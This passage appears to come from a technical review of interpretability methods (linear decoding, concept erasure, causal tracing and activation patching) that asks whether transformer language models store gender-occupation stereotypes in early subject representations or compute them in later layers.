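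Early layers might encode gender nonlinearly. Suppose they use two coordinates and give female-leaning occupations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and male-leaning ones (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so linear removal takes nothing out, but an MLP layer can recover gender from whether the signs match. D would not change, and the result would seem to support the combination account even though the early layers had supplied the gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) offers a method for such cases. In its experiments, which include gender in word embeddings, the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, so thorough removal risks erasing the occupation's identity too.

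A similar problem arises if gender is encoded along several directions. A gender direction estimated from "man" and "woman" may differ from the one that encodes gender in occupations. If it captures −1.2 of the nurse's −2, removing it changes D from −1.5 to −0.3, and the remaining −0.8 of the nurse's −2 looks like something a later layer added. Removing many directions to be safe can also shift the layer where an effect appears largest. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from BERT in two ways. An older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while the paper's own method removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

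The layer at which gender is removed also matters. If a researcher removes it at layer 5, the MLP in layer 6 can use the word's identity to add gender back at "nurse". D would then barely change, even though the enrichment account was true. *LEACE* deals with this by erasing at every layer in order, fitting each removal to vectors already altered by the earlier ones. It also compares the result with removing the same number of random directions, since almost any intervention does some damage. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69.

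### When both stages contribute

The two accounts may both be partly right. Chughtai and colleagues found that models recall facts by adding the contributions of several mechanisms, none of which has to be sufficient alone. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, and split each attention head's contribution to the logits by the position it came from.

For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", subject heads draw on the name and raise the logit of "basketball". Relation heads draw on "plays the sport of" and raise the logits of many sports, whoever the athlete is. Mixed heads draw on both. MLP layers at the last position also raise many sports without favouring the right one. "Basketball" comes out on top because it is the word that all four raise. Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the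 MLP layers 30%.

The researchers counted a head as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject as from the relation, though they call the boundaries between categories somewhat arbitrary. Subject heads also mattered more for some relations than for others. Removing their direct contribution raised the loss by 17% for sports but by 250% for the countries of landmarks. The researchers removed only direct contributions because later components often compensate when a whole head is missing.

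Subject heads raise "basketball" even when the prompt calls for Jordan's country. A head of this kind could similarly bring out the gender association of "nurse" after "said that", even though that phrase doesn't call for gender. The counterpart of a relation head would raise both "he" and "she" because the sentence calls for a pronoun. The equal part of that increase cancels in D, and only the difference between the two increases remains, in b(c). We therefore can't use D to explain why the model produces a pronoun at all.

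In the larger Pythia-6.9B, subject and relation were harder to separate. One head attended only to the relation words but still favoured basketball for Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. The preference disappeared when Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation words to the name, so information about the athlete had already moved to those words. Gender might move from "nurse" to "said" in the same way.

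A mixed account of stereotypes adds a late term to the formula:

D = b(c) + k(c) · g(s) + t(s, c)

Suppose "nurse" has g = −1.2 and t = −0.8, with k = 1, in a context that favours "he" by b = 1.5. The model prefers "he" with the early component alone (D = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3) or the late component alone (D = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7). With both, D = 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.5, and it prefers "she". Because the switch to "she" requires both components, there is no single answer to which stage holds the stereotype.

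The separating test would then partially change D, as it would if there were a second gender direction at the subject. To distinguish a late lookup from a second linear direction, a researcher could fit a new decoder to the vectors after the removal and test it on new occupations. The decoder would predict gender only if there were a second direction.

Chughtai and colleagues studied facts and did not test gender, so their percentages don't show how a pronoun's logit divides. More recent work on facts makes a mixture of the two accounts plausible. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* describes one route through the subject's representation and another through MLP layers at the last position. The two routes' contributions are additive, and most queries use both, in a balance that varies by query. For stereotypes, the balance could also vary by occupation.

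The table sets out what each kind of experiment should find if only one of the two accounts were true.

| Experiment | Enrichment account | Combination account |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding gender from the subject's vector, on occupations the decoder has not seen | Succeeds before later positions read the vector | Stays near chance |
| Causal tracing: corrupting the subject, then restoring single states | Restoring early states at the subject brings the preference back | Same result, because the later lookup needs the identity back |
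| Activation patching: swapping the whole subject vector between occupations | D moves to the other occupation's value | Same result |
| Activation patching: swapping only what early MLP layers write at the subject | D moves, unless the association sits in the embedding | D moves only as far as those outputs carry identity |
| Name substitution in different contexts | With one gender coordinate, names keep their order and all gaps scale together | The order may change, but need not |
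| Attention heads that carry gender to the pronoun | The head's input already has a shared gender component | Gender first appears in the head's output or in a later layer |
| Conflicting context: a later pronoun contradicts the stereotype | The subject's vector keeps its gender component, and the later evidence outweighs it | The subject's vector has no gender component to outweigh |
| Ablation: removing the gender component at the subject and keeping identity | The gap between occupations closes, including for new ones | The gap stays for new occupations |
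| Weight editing in early MLP layers | The edit removes the source of the preference, unless that source is the embedding | The edit can still work by adding an opposing signal |

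## Decoding: what can be read from an occupation's representation

Decoding means computing a property of a word from its vector. Researchers did this with occupations before transformers existed, using static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) mainly used a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. These vectors are roughly comparable to the embedding that a transformer looks up before its first layer runs, because no layer has processed either one.

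### The gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction from male to female. A single pair is noisy, because "man", for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including three pairs of pronouns, family terms such as "mother" and "father", and the names "Mary" and "John". If dᵢ is the difference within pair i, the gender direction g is the vector of length one that maximises

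Σᵢ (g · dᵢ)²

The gender direction g is the first principal component of the differences and accounts for most of their variance. The gender coordinate of a word with vector w is w · g. A positive coordinate means female, whereas a positive logit difference favours "he".

Occupations already differ along such a direction. On the plain she–he axis, the most female occupations include "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and the most male include "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain". The positions have a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, and of 0.81 with the positions in a second embedding, learned from web pages by a different method, GloVe. The ordering is evidence that the vectors share a gender component, because if each held only a separate code for its occupation, there would be no reason for "nurse"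 and "captain" to fall on opposite sides of an axis defined by two pronouns.

That component is small. Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine with g averages 0.08, compared with an expected 0.05 or so for two random directions in 300 dimensions. It also mixes definitional gender with stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowdworkers for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Whether a word was closer to "she" or to "he" matched its expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. So the axis alone can't distinguish the definitional gender of "waitress" from the stereotyped gender of "nurse", although a different direction in the same embedding separates words with definitional gender from the rest.

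These numbers don't carry over to GPT-2 or GPT-J, because next-token prediction shapes a transformer's embedding table differently from how word2vec's training shapes its vectors. They do show that training on ordinary text can put gender into an occupation's vector without any transformer layers. Showing that early MLP layers create the association therefore requires comparing how well a decoder recovers gender after those layers with how well it does from the embedding. If the results are equal, the layers have only passed the association along.

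### A decoder taken from the model itself

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison in a study of 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. It classes seven of the relations as implicit biases, including one that links occupations to a gender, as in "doctor" and "man".

Let s be the vector at the subject's last token after some layer, and let F(s) be the final vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the answer. F covers everything the network does in between, with the words of the prompt held fixed. It is far from linear, but near any particular subject s₀ a straight-line approximation works:

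F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J · (s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each coordinate of the output for a small change in each coordinate of s. Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged. W is the mean of the eight Jacobians, and b is the mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. Their decoder, which they call a linear relational embedding (LRE), is

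LRE(s) = βWs + b

The factor β corrects for slopes that come out too shallow, and is 2.25 for GPT-J. The researchers derived the decoder from the model's later layers rather than training it on labels.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top-scoring token matches the model's own. Causality runs the map backwards. To change the model's answer from o to o′, the researchers add

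Δs = W†(o′ − o)

to the subject's vector, where o and o′ are the final vectors that produce the two answers. W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because a full inverse would amplify noise. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes the new answer.

When there are only two possible answers, and leaving out the rescaling, the LRE's score for "man" minus its score for "woman" is a constant plus the dot product of s with one fixed vector. This is the earlier formula D = b(c) + k(c) · g(s), so the LRE for occupations and gender in effect estimates a gender direction, based on what the later layers respond to.

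The table gives the results for GPT-J, with two factual relations for comparison. The number of subjects is an average over 24 trials with different sets of eight examples.

| Relation | Possible answers | Layer read | Subjects tested | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Occupation to age | 2 | 5 | 25.7 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Characteristic to gender | 2 | 1 | 15.9 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
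| Name to gender | 2 | embedding | 11.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Name to religion | 5 | 4 | 17.0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Name to birthplace | 8 | 7 | 17.1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 3 | 16.0 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6 | 90.2 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The seventh bias relation, from university degrees to gender, has no score for GPT-J.

The first row appears to favour the enrichment account. After layer 4 of 28, the vector for an occupation is enough to predict GPT-J's answer about gender almost every time. The LRE was also more faithful on the vector from the chosen layer than on the raw embedding, both for the bias relations as a group and for the other groups. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to enrichment in the early layers. However, they chose the layer in each row for its causality score, so layer 4 need not be where gender first becomes readable. The score on the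 embedding can also be low because, when a subject has several tokens, the embedding of the last one contains nothing about the others.

First names are the exception. Gender was best read from the embedding, as Chughtai and colleagues had suspected, while religion was best read after layer 4 and birthplace after layer 7. Decoding from the name alone can't show whether the surrounding sentence changes what the name contributes.

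The decoding results could be an artefact of the prompts. Each prompt begins with solved examples, so attention could carry the topic of gender from those examples to the occupation before the decoder reads it. Hernandez and colleagues checked for this by applying their decoders to subjects with no surrounding text and report similar results, so the information they decode doesn't seem to depend on a prompt that asks for it.

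### How much the scores can support

The seven bias relations contain 213 examples, but only 96 remain after the researchers set aside those used for estimation and those that GPT-J answers differently from the dataset. The relation between occupations and gender has 19 words. Eight are used for the estimate, and GPT-J gives the expected answer for about 9.6 of the other 11 on average. A faithfulness of 0.98 means roughly one mismatch in every five trials, and all 24 trials draw on the same 19 words. Excluding GPT-J's unexpected answers also removes the occupations for which it doesn't follow the stereotype, including any where later layers cancel a stereotyped association.

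With two possible answers, a map that ignores the subject and always returns the same word will be right about half the time, or more often if one answer dominates. The 0.68 for occupations and age may be little better than that. The contrast between 0.98 for gender and 0.06 for company CEOs is also weak evidence that stereotypes are easier to decode than facts, since the CEO decoder has to find one name among 287. Capitals, with 24 possible answers, are a fairer comparison, and their score of 0.88 is only 0.10 below the score for gender.

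For the same reason, perfect causality is easier to achieve than it looks. An edit only has to push the vector across the boundary between two answers, whereas faithfulness requires the decoder to put each occupation on the correct side. For occupations and age, causality is 1.00 but faithfulness is 0.68.

A more basic problem is that the decoder comes from the later layers, so it includes whatever they store. In the worked example, the five occupations have pure identity codes, and the weights of one attention head act as a lookup table. That head is linear, so its Jacobian is the table, including the librarian's entry, even if the researcher computed it at the nurse and the carpenter. The LRE would be perfectly faithful on unseen occupations, and its edits would work, although none of the vectors contained a shared gender component. The combination account therefore predicts near-chance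 decoding only for decoders fitted to labels. The occupation result is evidence against a strongly non-linear computation in the later layers, but it can't rule out a lookup in an attention head's weights.

### Decoders fitted to labels, and what makes a relation decodable

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) train decoders on the dataset's answers instead of deriving them from the Jacobian. They then apply each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. In GPT-J, the decoders for the gender of occupations, of characteristics and of university degrees were interchangeable, each scoring about 0.65 on any of the three relations. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristics decoder did.

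A map trained on occupations cannot have memorised answers for university degrees, so this transfer is better evidence of a shared gender component than a high LRE score. The score of 0.65 is still modest evidence, because always answering "man" or always answering "woman" could reach about 0.5. It is also well below the 0.98 that Hernandez and colleagues report for occupations in the same model, but they count agreement with the model's answer on filtered examples, while Christ and colleagues count agreement with the dataset's answer.

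Christ and colleagues found that the decoders for the gender of named authors, scientists, athletes, actors and fictional characters formed a separate group, although they had expected all their gender relations to group together. GPT-J may therefore encode the gender of a named person along different directions from the gender it associates with an occupation. If so, removing a direction estimated from famous people could leave much of the gender association in the representation of "nurse".

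In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) study why some relations decode linearly and others don't. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used Jacobians from that prompt to read out what the subject's vector makes available. They then checked how highly this readout ranks the model's answer for a given relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LRE, although the readout contained no information about the relation. In GPT-J, the correlation was 0.43. They interpret this to mean that a relation is linearly decodable to the extent that the subject already evokes the answer.

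In another experiment, they separated the two parts of the LRE. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant b from the capital relation with the subject term βWs from the largest-city relation. The result still named 12 capitals, as many as the original LRE had. The constant seems to select the relation, while the subject term supplies general information about the country. We would expect this result if enrichment works for facts. If occupations work the same way, the representation of "nurse" would include gender among the general information available to any prompt.

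Rohweder and colleagues left occupations out, however, because completing "a nurse is known for" doesn't require a fact about an individual. Their explanation also fits the gender of first names badly. The decoder for gender was about 29 percentage points more faithful than the readout predicted, because no name is chiefly known for its gender and the decoder has only two answers to choose from. A decoder from occupation to gender has the same two answers, so high faithfulness there doesn't show that gender is prominent in the occupation's representation.

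### Gender by layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily gender can be read across the layers of several encoder models, including BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions. They used 396,347 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender. They trained a classifier on the models' vectors for a small block of biographies, used it to predict the labels of the next block, added that block to the training data, and so on. The fewer bits it takes to encode the labels given these predictions, the more easily gender can be read from the vectors. Information that a classifier finds after a few examples therefore scores higher than information it finds only after thousands.

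They repeated the measurement on networks of the same design with random weights. In the trained models, gender became harder to read through the early and middle layers, and close to the final layers it was harder to read than in the random networks. It then became easiest to read in the last layer. A decoder that succeeds in a middle layer may therefore be using little that the model learned. The labels describe real people, whose gender the text may state through a name or pronoun, so the curves show how gender information in general changes across layers, not how a stereotype about an occupation develops.

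Cassese and colleagues measured the probability of stereotyped words themselves, layer by layer, at the position where the answer appears. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector, as Geva and colleagues did with subjects. For the sentences about race, the stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated words each had about a third of the probability in the first and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The stereotyped word's share was 59% in the second-to-last layer. In Gemma 2, its share reached 82.5% in the second-to-last layer, and the last layer reduced it to 62.5%.

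Both accounts predict a late rise at the output position, because the answer has to arrive there in either case. The logit lens can also miss information that middle layers hold in a different form from the one the output step uses. To separate the accounts, a researcher would have to track, at the occupation's last token, the coordinate along a direction estimated from pairs such as "mother" and "father".

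### Why decodable does not mean used

A decoder can learn the task even if the vectors don't encode the property, and this is easy with only 19 occupations and the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's vectors. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they assign random labels to the same words and train the same decoder on them. Only accuracy above that baseline counts as evidence that the vectors contain the information. Control tasks don't show whether the model uses the information, since a vector may encode a property that no later layer uses.

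Hernandez and colleagues found many cases in which a fact could be decoded from the subject's representation but the model didn't give it as the answer. In 11,891 prompts, they stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while the LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%. Models can also state facts that these methods fail to decode. GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of dozens of companies, yet none of the linear methods they tried could decode more than 6% of them from the company's vector. Failing to decode a stereotype from the representation of "nurse" would therefore not show that the representation lacks it.

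Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar gap when testing methods for reducing bias. These methods sometimes made gender easier to read from a model's internal vectors while reducing the bias in its outputs, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

Testing whether a model uses the decoded information requires changing its representation. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) decoded relations described in a prompt, such as family trees and metro maps. When they altered the part of the representation that their decoder reads, the model's predictions shifted. Similarly, for occupations and gender, the causality score shows that GPT-J's answer responds to changes along the decoded direction. Some response is expected, however, because the Jacobian picks out directions to which the output is sensitive. An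 edit large enough to turn "man" into "woman" may also move the vector further than the distance between any two real occupations. Patching experiments avoid such oversized edits by swapping in the vector of an actual occupation.

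## Causal tracing: corrupting a sentence and restoring its parts

Unlike decoding, causal tracing changes a model's internal states during a run and measures the effect on the output. It grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it acts. In a standard example, a drug has a side effect that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, the mediator. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the nurse prompt, with parts of GPT-2 as the mediators.

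### Replacing "nurse" with "man"

Their measure y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For "The nurse said that", y is p(he)/p(she), or about 0.14. The intervention replaces the occupation with a word of the opposite definitional gender, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". With "man", y rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

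TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Now let z be a mediator, such as a few coordinates of the vector at the occupation. Two mixed runs divide the effect:

direct effect = y(text with "man", z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(text with "nurse", z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The direct effect is the effect that remains when z can't change, and the indirect effect is the effect transmitted through z alone. Vig and colleagues averaged each over many prompts.

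These averages depend heavily on extreme cases. For a female-stereotyped occupation, y is the exponential of the logit difference D, so TE = exp(D(man) − D(nurse)) − 1. A prompt where the swap moves D by 7 therefore contributes about twelve times as much to the average as one where it moves D by 4.5. The average total effect is 225 in GPT-2 XL and 116 in GPT-2 medium. If every prompt within a model had the same effect, this roughly twofold gap in measured bias would correspond to a difference of only about 0.7 in how far the swap moves D.

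For the experiments on neurons, the researchers combined 17 templates with 169 occupations that are single tokens in GPT-2. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the vector at the occupation after a given layer. The strongest indirect effects came from the embedding and the first layer, with a small rise in the middle layers of the trained models. In GPT-2 small, replacing the most influential 4% of neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them. (The attention heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, but on different sentences.)

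When the researchers replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they", only about 30 of the 100 most influential neurons in GPT-2 small were in the embedding and first layer. The researchers take this as evidence that embeddings lack gender-neutral information, but note that "they" may refer to a group of other people.

The effect could be concentrated in the embedding and first layer even if the stereotype were not present from the start. The replacement values come from "man", so they add definitional gender to the sentence. The embedding of "man" can encode maleness even if the embedding of "nurse" contains nothing about gender. Replacing every coordinate of the embedding also turns the input into "The man said that", so the indirect effect there must equal the total effect. By the later layers, some attention heads have already read "nurse", so a replacement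 there can't affect them.

### The three runs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adapted mediation analysis to facts, corrupting the prompt with noise instead of a substitute word. Its procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record all internal states and the probability p of "Seattle".
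2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and let the network continue. The noise is three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings. The probability of "Seattle" is now p\*.
3. In the restoration run, they use the same noisy embeddings but set one state, at one position and layer, back to its clean value. Everything after it runs normally, and the probability is p\*(restored).

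The total effect is p − p\*, and the indirect effect of the restored state is p\*(restored) − p\*. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token.

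A restored state also changes the input to every later layer at its position. To measure how much of the state's effect depends on the MLP layers there, Meng and colleagues severed those layers by holding their outputs at the values from the corrupted run while restoring the state. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Severing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. They concluded that the model recalls facts about the subject in its middle MLP layers.

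Causal tracing was designed for prompts with a right answer, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as a procedure for correctly predicted completions. Researchers studying stereotypes have to replace p with a measure of bias, and their choice of measure affects the results.

### Tracing bias in language models

In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the closest counterpart to the factual experiments. They traced 1,000 sentences about occupations, such as "The nurse is crying because", through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and measured the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Like Meng and colleagues, they used noise of three standard deviations, but they added it to every token in the sentence. Because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer has little effect, they restored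 ten neighbouring layers at a time.

The noise reduced the gap between the pronouns by an average of 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J. MLP outputs had the largest effect in the bottom layers at the occupation's last token, and attention outputs had the largest effect in the top layers at the last position. Both peaks were more pronounced in GPT-J. Some later MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, around layer 35 of 48, also contributed. When Cai and colleagues severed the MLP layers, restoring states in the bottom layers no longer had an effect, while the effect of restoring states in the top layers changed little. They conclude that the bottom MLP layers generate the gender bias and that attention passes it on, as the enrichment account predicts.

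The absolute gap is a poor measure of a preference between two pronouns. For "The nurse said that", it is about 19 percentage points. If noise made both pronouns ten times less likely, the gap would fall to about 2 points, but D would stay at −1.98. If noise swapped the two probabilities, the gap would stay at 19 points, but D would move from −1.98 to +1.98. The first case matters more here because noise on "because" makes pronouns in general less likely to come next. Some of the late peak at the last position may therefore come from pronouns becoming likely again, and have little to do with gender.

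Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation*, kept the sign and added noise only to the occupation. They studied LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and used the crowdworkers' ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. Each occupation has a definitional score x_f and a stereotype score x_s, both from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for example, has x_f = 0 and x_s = 0.6. They then fitted

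p(he) − p(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

across all prompts. In the 7B model, a_s was 0.235, a_f was 0.320 and b was 0.072, so definitional gender had a stronger influence than stereotype, and the model leaned towards "he" by default. The fit explained about half of the variance.

Limisiewicz and colleagues restored one MLP output at a time and fitted the equation again for each layer and position, which gave separate maps for stereotype and definitional gender. The fit was best at the occupation in layers 0 to 5 and at the last position in layers 18 to 25 of 32. The larger models showed the same pattern at corresponding depths. In the last few layers the coefficients were slightly negative, so those MLP layers seem to counteract the bias.

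*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias in GPT-2 medium with 500 StereoSet items. The study added noise to words that name a gender or a racial group, such as "she" or "mother", and measured the absolute difference in log probability between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. For gender, MLP layers 0 to 5 at these words had much more effect than attention, and the effect peaked at layer 5. For race, the range was layers 0 to 10. In higher layers, the token just before the stereotyped word became important.

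In these experiments, the text states the gender and the model supplies a trait, as in "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", whereas the nurse prompt states an occupation and the model supplies the gender. The result may show that early layers matter when a model associates "girls" with softness, but it doesn't show where a model associates "nurse" with "she".

| Study | Model | Noise on | Early site | Late site |
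|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (facts) | GPT-2 XL | Subject | Middle MLP layers, last subject token | Attention, last position |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Every token | Bottom MLP layers, last occupation token | Top attention layers, last position |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Occupation | MLP layers 0–5, occupation | MLP layers 18–25, last position |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Gender or race words | MLP layers 0–5 (gender) or 0–10 (race), same words | Upper layers, token before the stereotyped word |

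### Why the reported layers differ

The measurements in the two papers on occupations are closer than their abstracts suggest. Cai and colleagues point to the bottom MLP layers, while Limisiewicz and colleagues call the "mid-upper" ones most prone to convey bias, but the LLaMA results also show an early site at the occupation. Limisiewicz and colleagues concentrated on the later site because it seemed to carry less information about definitional gender, which they wanted to preserve when editing the model, and because they expected changes there to generalise better to occupations they had not used. The later site also has a partial match in GPT-2 XL at layer 35, which is about 73% of the way through the network, compared with 56% to 78% for layers 18 to 25 of LLaMA 7B.

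The late MLP site could support the combination account, since a layer there might convert the identity of "nurse" into a preference for "she". But the layer could also be amplifying a gender signal that attention has already brought from the occupation. The weaker response to definitional gender gives some reason to prefer the first explanation, because a layer that amplified any gender signal should respond to "actress" at least as strongly as to "nurse". But attention may already have largely determined the pronoun for "actress", so that the MLP layers could add little, especially as the measure uses probabilities, which can't rise above 1.

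In GPT-2 XL, the early peak is around layer 15 for facts but in the bottom layers for occupations. The number of tokens may explain this. The model has to combine the tokens of "Space Needle" before the last one can identify the building, whereas "nurse" identifies the occupation from the start. If the noise affects only a single-token occupation, restoring its embedding undoes the corruption completely. The indirect effect at that point is then 100% of the total, so an early peak in the residual stream would not be evidence about stereotypes.

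Windows of ten layers make the location even less precise. They cover about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers and more than a third of GPT-J's, so a peak centred on one layer could come from layers some distance away.

### Restoring the occupation along with its gender

The main weakness of tracing as a test of the two accounts is that a clean state at "nurse" restores everything the noise removed, including which occupation the sentence is about. In the earlier worked example, D after "said that" was −1.5 for the nurse and 2.0 for the carpenter. Suppose noise makes the two indistinguishable and leaves D at 0.25 for both. On the enrichment account, restoring the nurse's vector brings back its gender coordinate of −2, and D returns to −1.5. On the combination account, the vector has no gender coordinate, but it again identifies the nurse, so the later layers look up "nurse" in their table and D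 also returns to −1.5. Restoration changes D by −1.75 in both cases, so an early peak can't distinguish the two accounts.

Fitting the results to stereotype ratings, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. If later layers look up gender from an occupation's identity, restoring that identity will also produce preferences that follow the ratings. The regression separates words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", from stereotyped ones, such as "nurse", but it doesn't show whether the restored representation of "nurse" contains a gender association or only the occupation's identity.

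Restoring only the MLP outputs is a narrower test because the embedding stays noisy. An MLP layer could still write information that helps identify the occupation, such as that it is a medical job, and a later layer could use this to predict the pronoun. A useful control would be to trace another property of the same occupations, such as a nurse's workplace. If the pronoun and "hospital" had the same early peak, the peak would probably mark where the occupation becomes identifiable. A peak specific to the pronoun would be better evidence that gender is present there.

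The severed run, which holds the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, helps test whether later attention heads can produce "she" from the clean embedding of "nurse" alone. They could do this if a head's weights turned the bare identity of "nurse" into "she", or if the embedding already contained the association in a form that later heads can use. In either case, restoring the embedding should keep most of its effect in the severed run. Cai and colleagues found that restored states in the bottom layers lose their effect without the MLP layers, which counts against both possibilities. The MLP layers at the occupation seem to contribute something the later network needs.

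The MLP layers may only be putting the occupation's identity into a form that heads in upper layers can use, with the gender association added later. Those heads may be unable to extract the identity of "nurse" from a nearly raw embedding.

Severing the MLP layers removes their contribution, but it also adds misleading information to the clean state, because the frozen outputs were computed for a noisy word. A restored embedding of "nurse" might lose its effect because these outputs obscure it, even if the later layers could otherwise have used it. Some of the difference between lower and higher layers is also built into the test. A state restored near the top has few MLP layers left above it, so severing them can't change much. The comparison with severed attention, which showed no similar transition for facts, is therefore more informative than the decline by itself.

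### Problems with noise

In their appendix, Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the strength of the noise and tracked the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Noise below three standard deviations did not fully remove the stereotype, so the corrupted run still contained some of the information that restoration was meant to bring back. They warn that stronger noise could also remove the information that the subject is a person. Restoring the occupation would then make both "he" and "she" more likely, and the gap between their probabilities could widen even if their ratio stayed the same.

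The same multiplier may not have the same effect elsewhere. Cai and colleagues used three standard deviations on whole sentences in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Xu and colleagues based their noise on the embeddings of 1,000 subjects from the factual experiments, not on those of the gender and race words they corrupted. Meng and colleagues report that their results held under different noise settings, but they tested facts, where the noise only has to make the model lose the answer. A pronoun prompt still produces some preference after the noise has made the occupation unreadable.

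In the LLaMA models that preference is for "he", since b was positive at every size, between 0.070 and 0.095 before editing. Noise that erases "nurse" therefore tends to move the output away from its clean value, while noise that erases "mechanic" may leave the output favoring the same pronoun. If so, tracing has more to restore for female-stereotyped occupations, and an average over all occupations will mostly reflect the female-stereotyped ones.

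## Activation patching: swapping what early layers write at the subject

Activation patching uses a second sentence instead of the noise used in causal tracing. A researcher runs the model on "The nanny said that", stores some of its internal states, and inserts them at the same places while the model processes "The doctor said that". If the model's preferred pronoun changes from "he" to "she", the inserted states were enough to cause the change. Vig and colleagues had already swapped states this way, using a sentence with "man" in place of "nurse".

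The choice between noise and a second sentence affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise on the subject produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, nearly eliminated the peak. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. On clean text, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Noise therefore disrupts later components as well as removing information about the subject. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are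 false, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. But the early peaks that Cai and colleagues and Limisiewicz and colleagues found for occupations may be exaggerated.

A second sentence also lets the researcher choose what to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two sentences. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the definitional gender but also removes the occupation. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which tests a method for finding the components behind a behaviour, still uses such pairs. Replacing "doctor" with "nanny" compares two occupations, neither of which states a gender. But it also changes the person's duties, workplace and training, and no pair of real occupations differs only in its gender association.

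### Wrestlers and nannies

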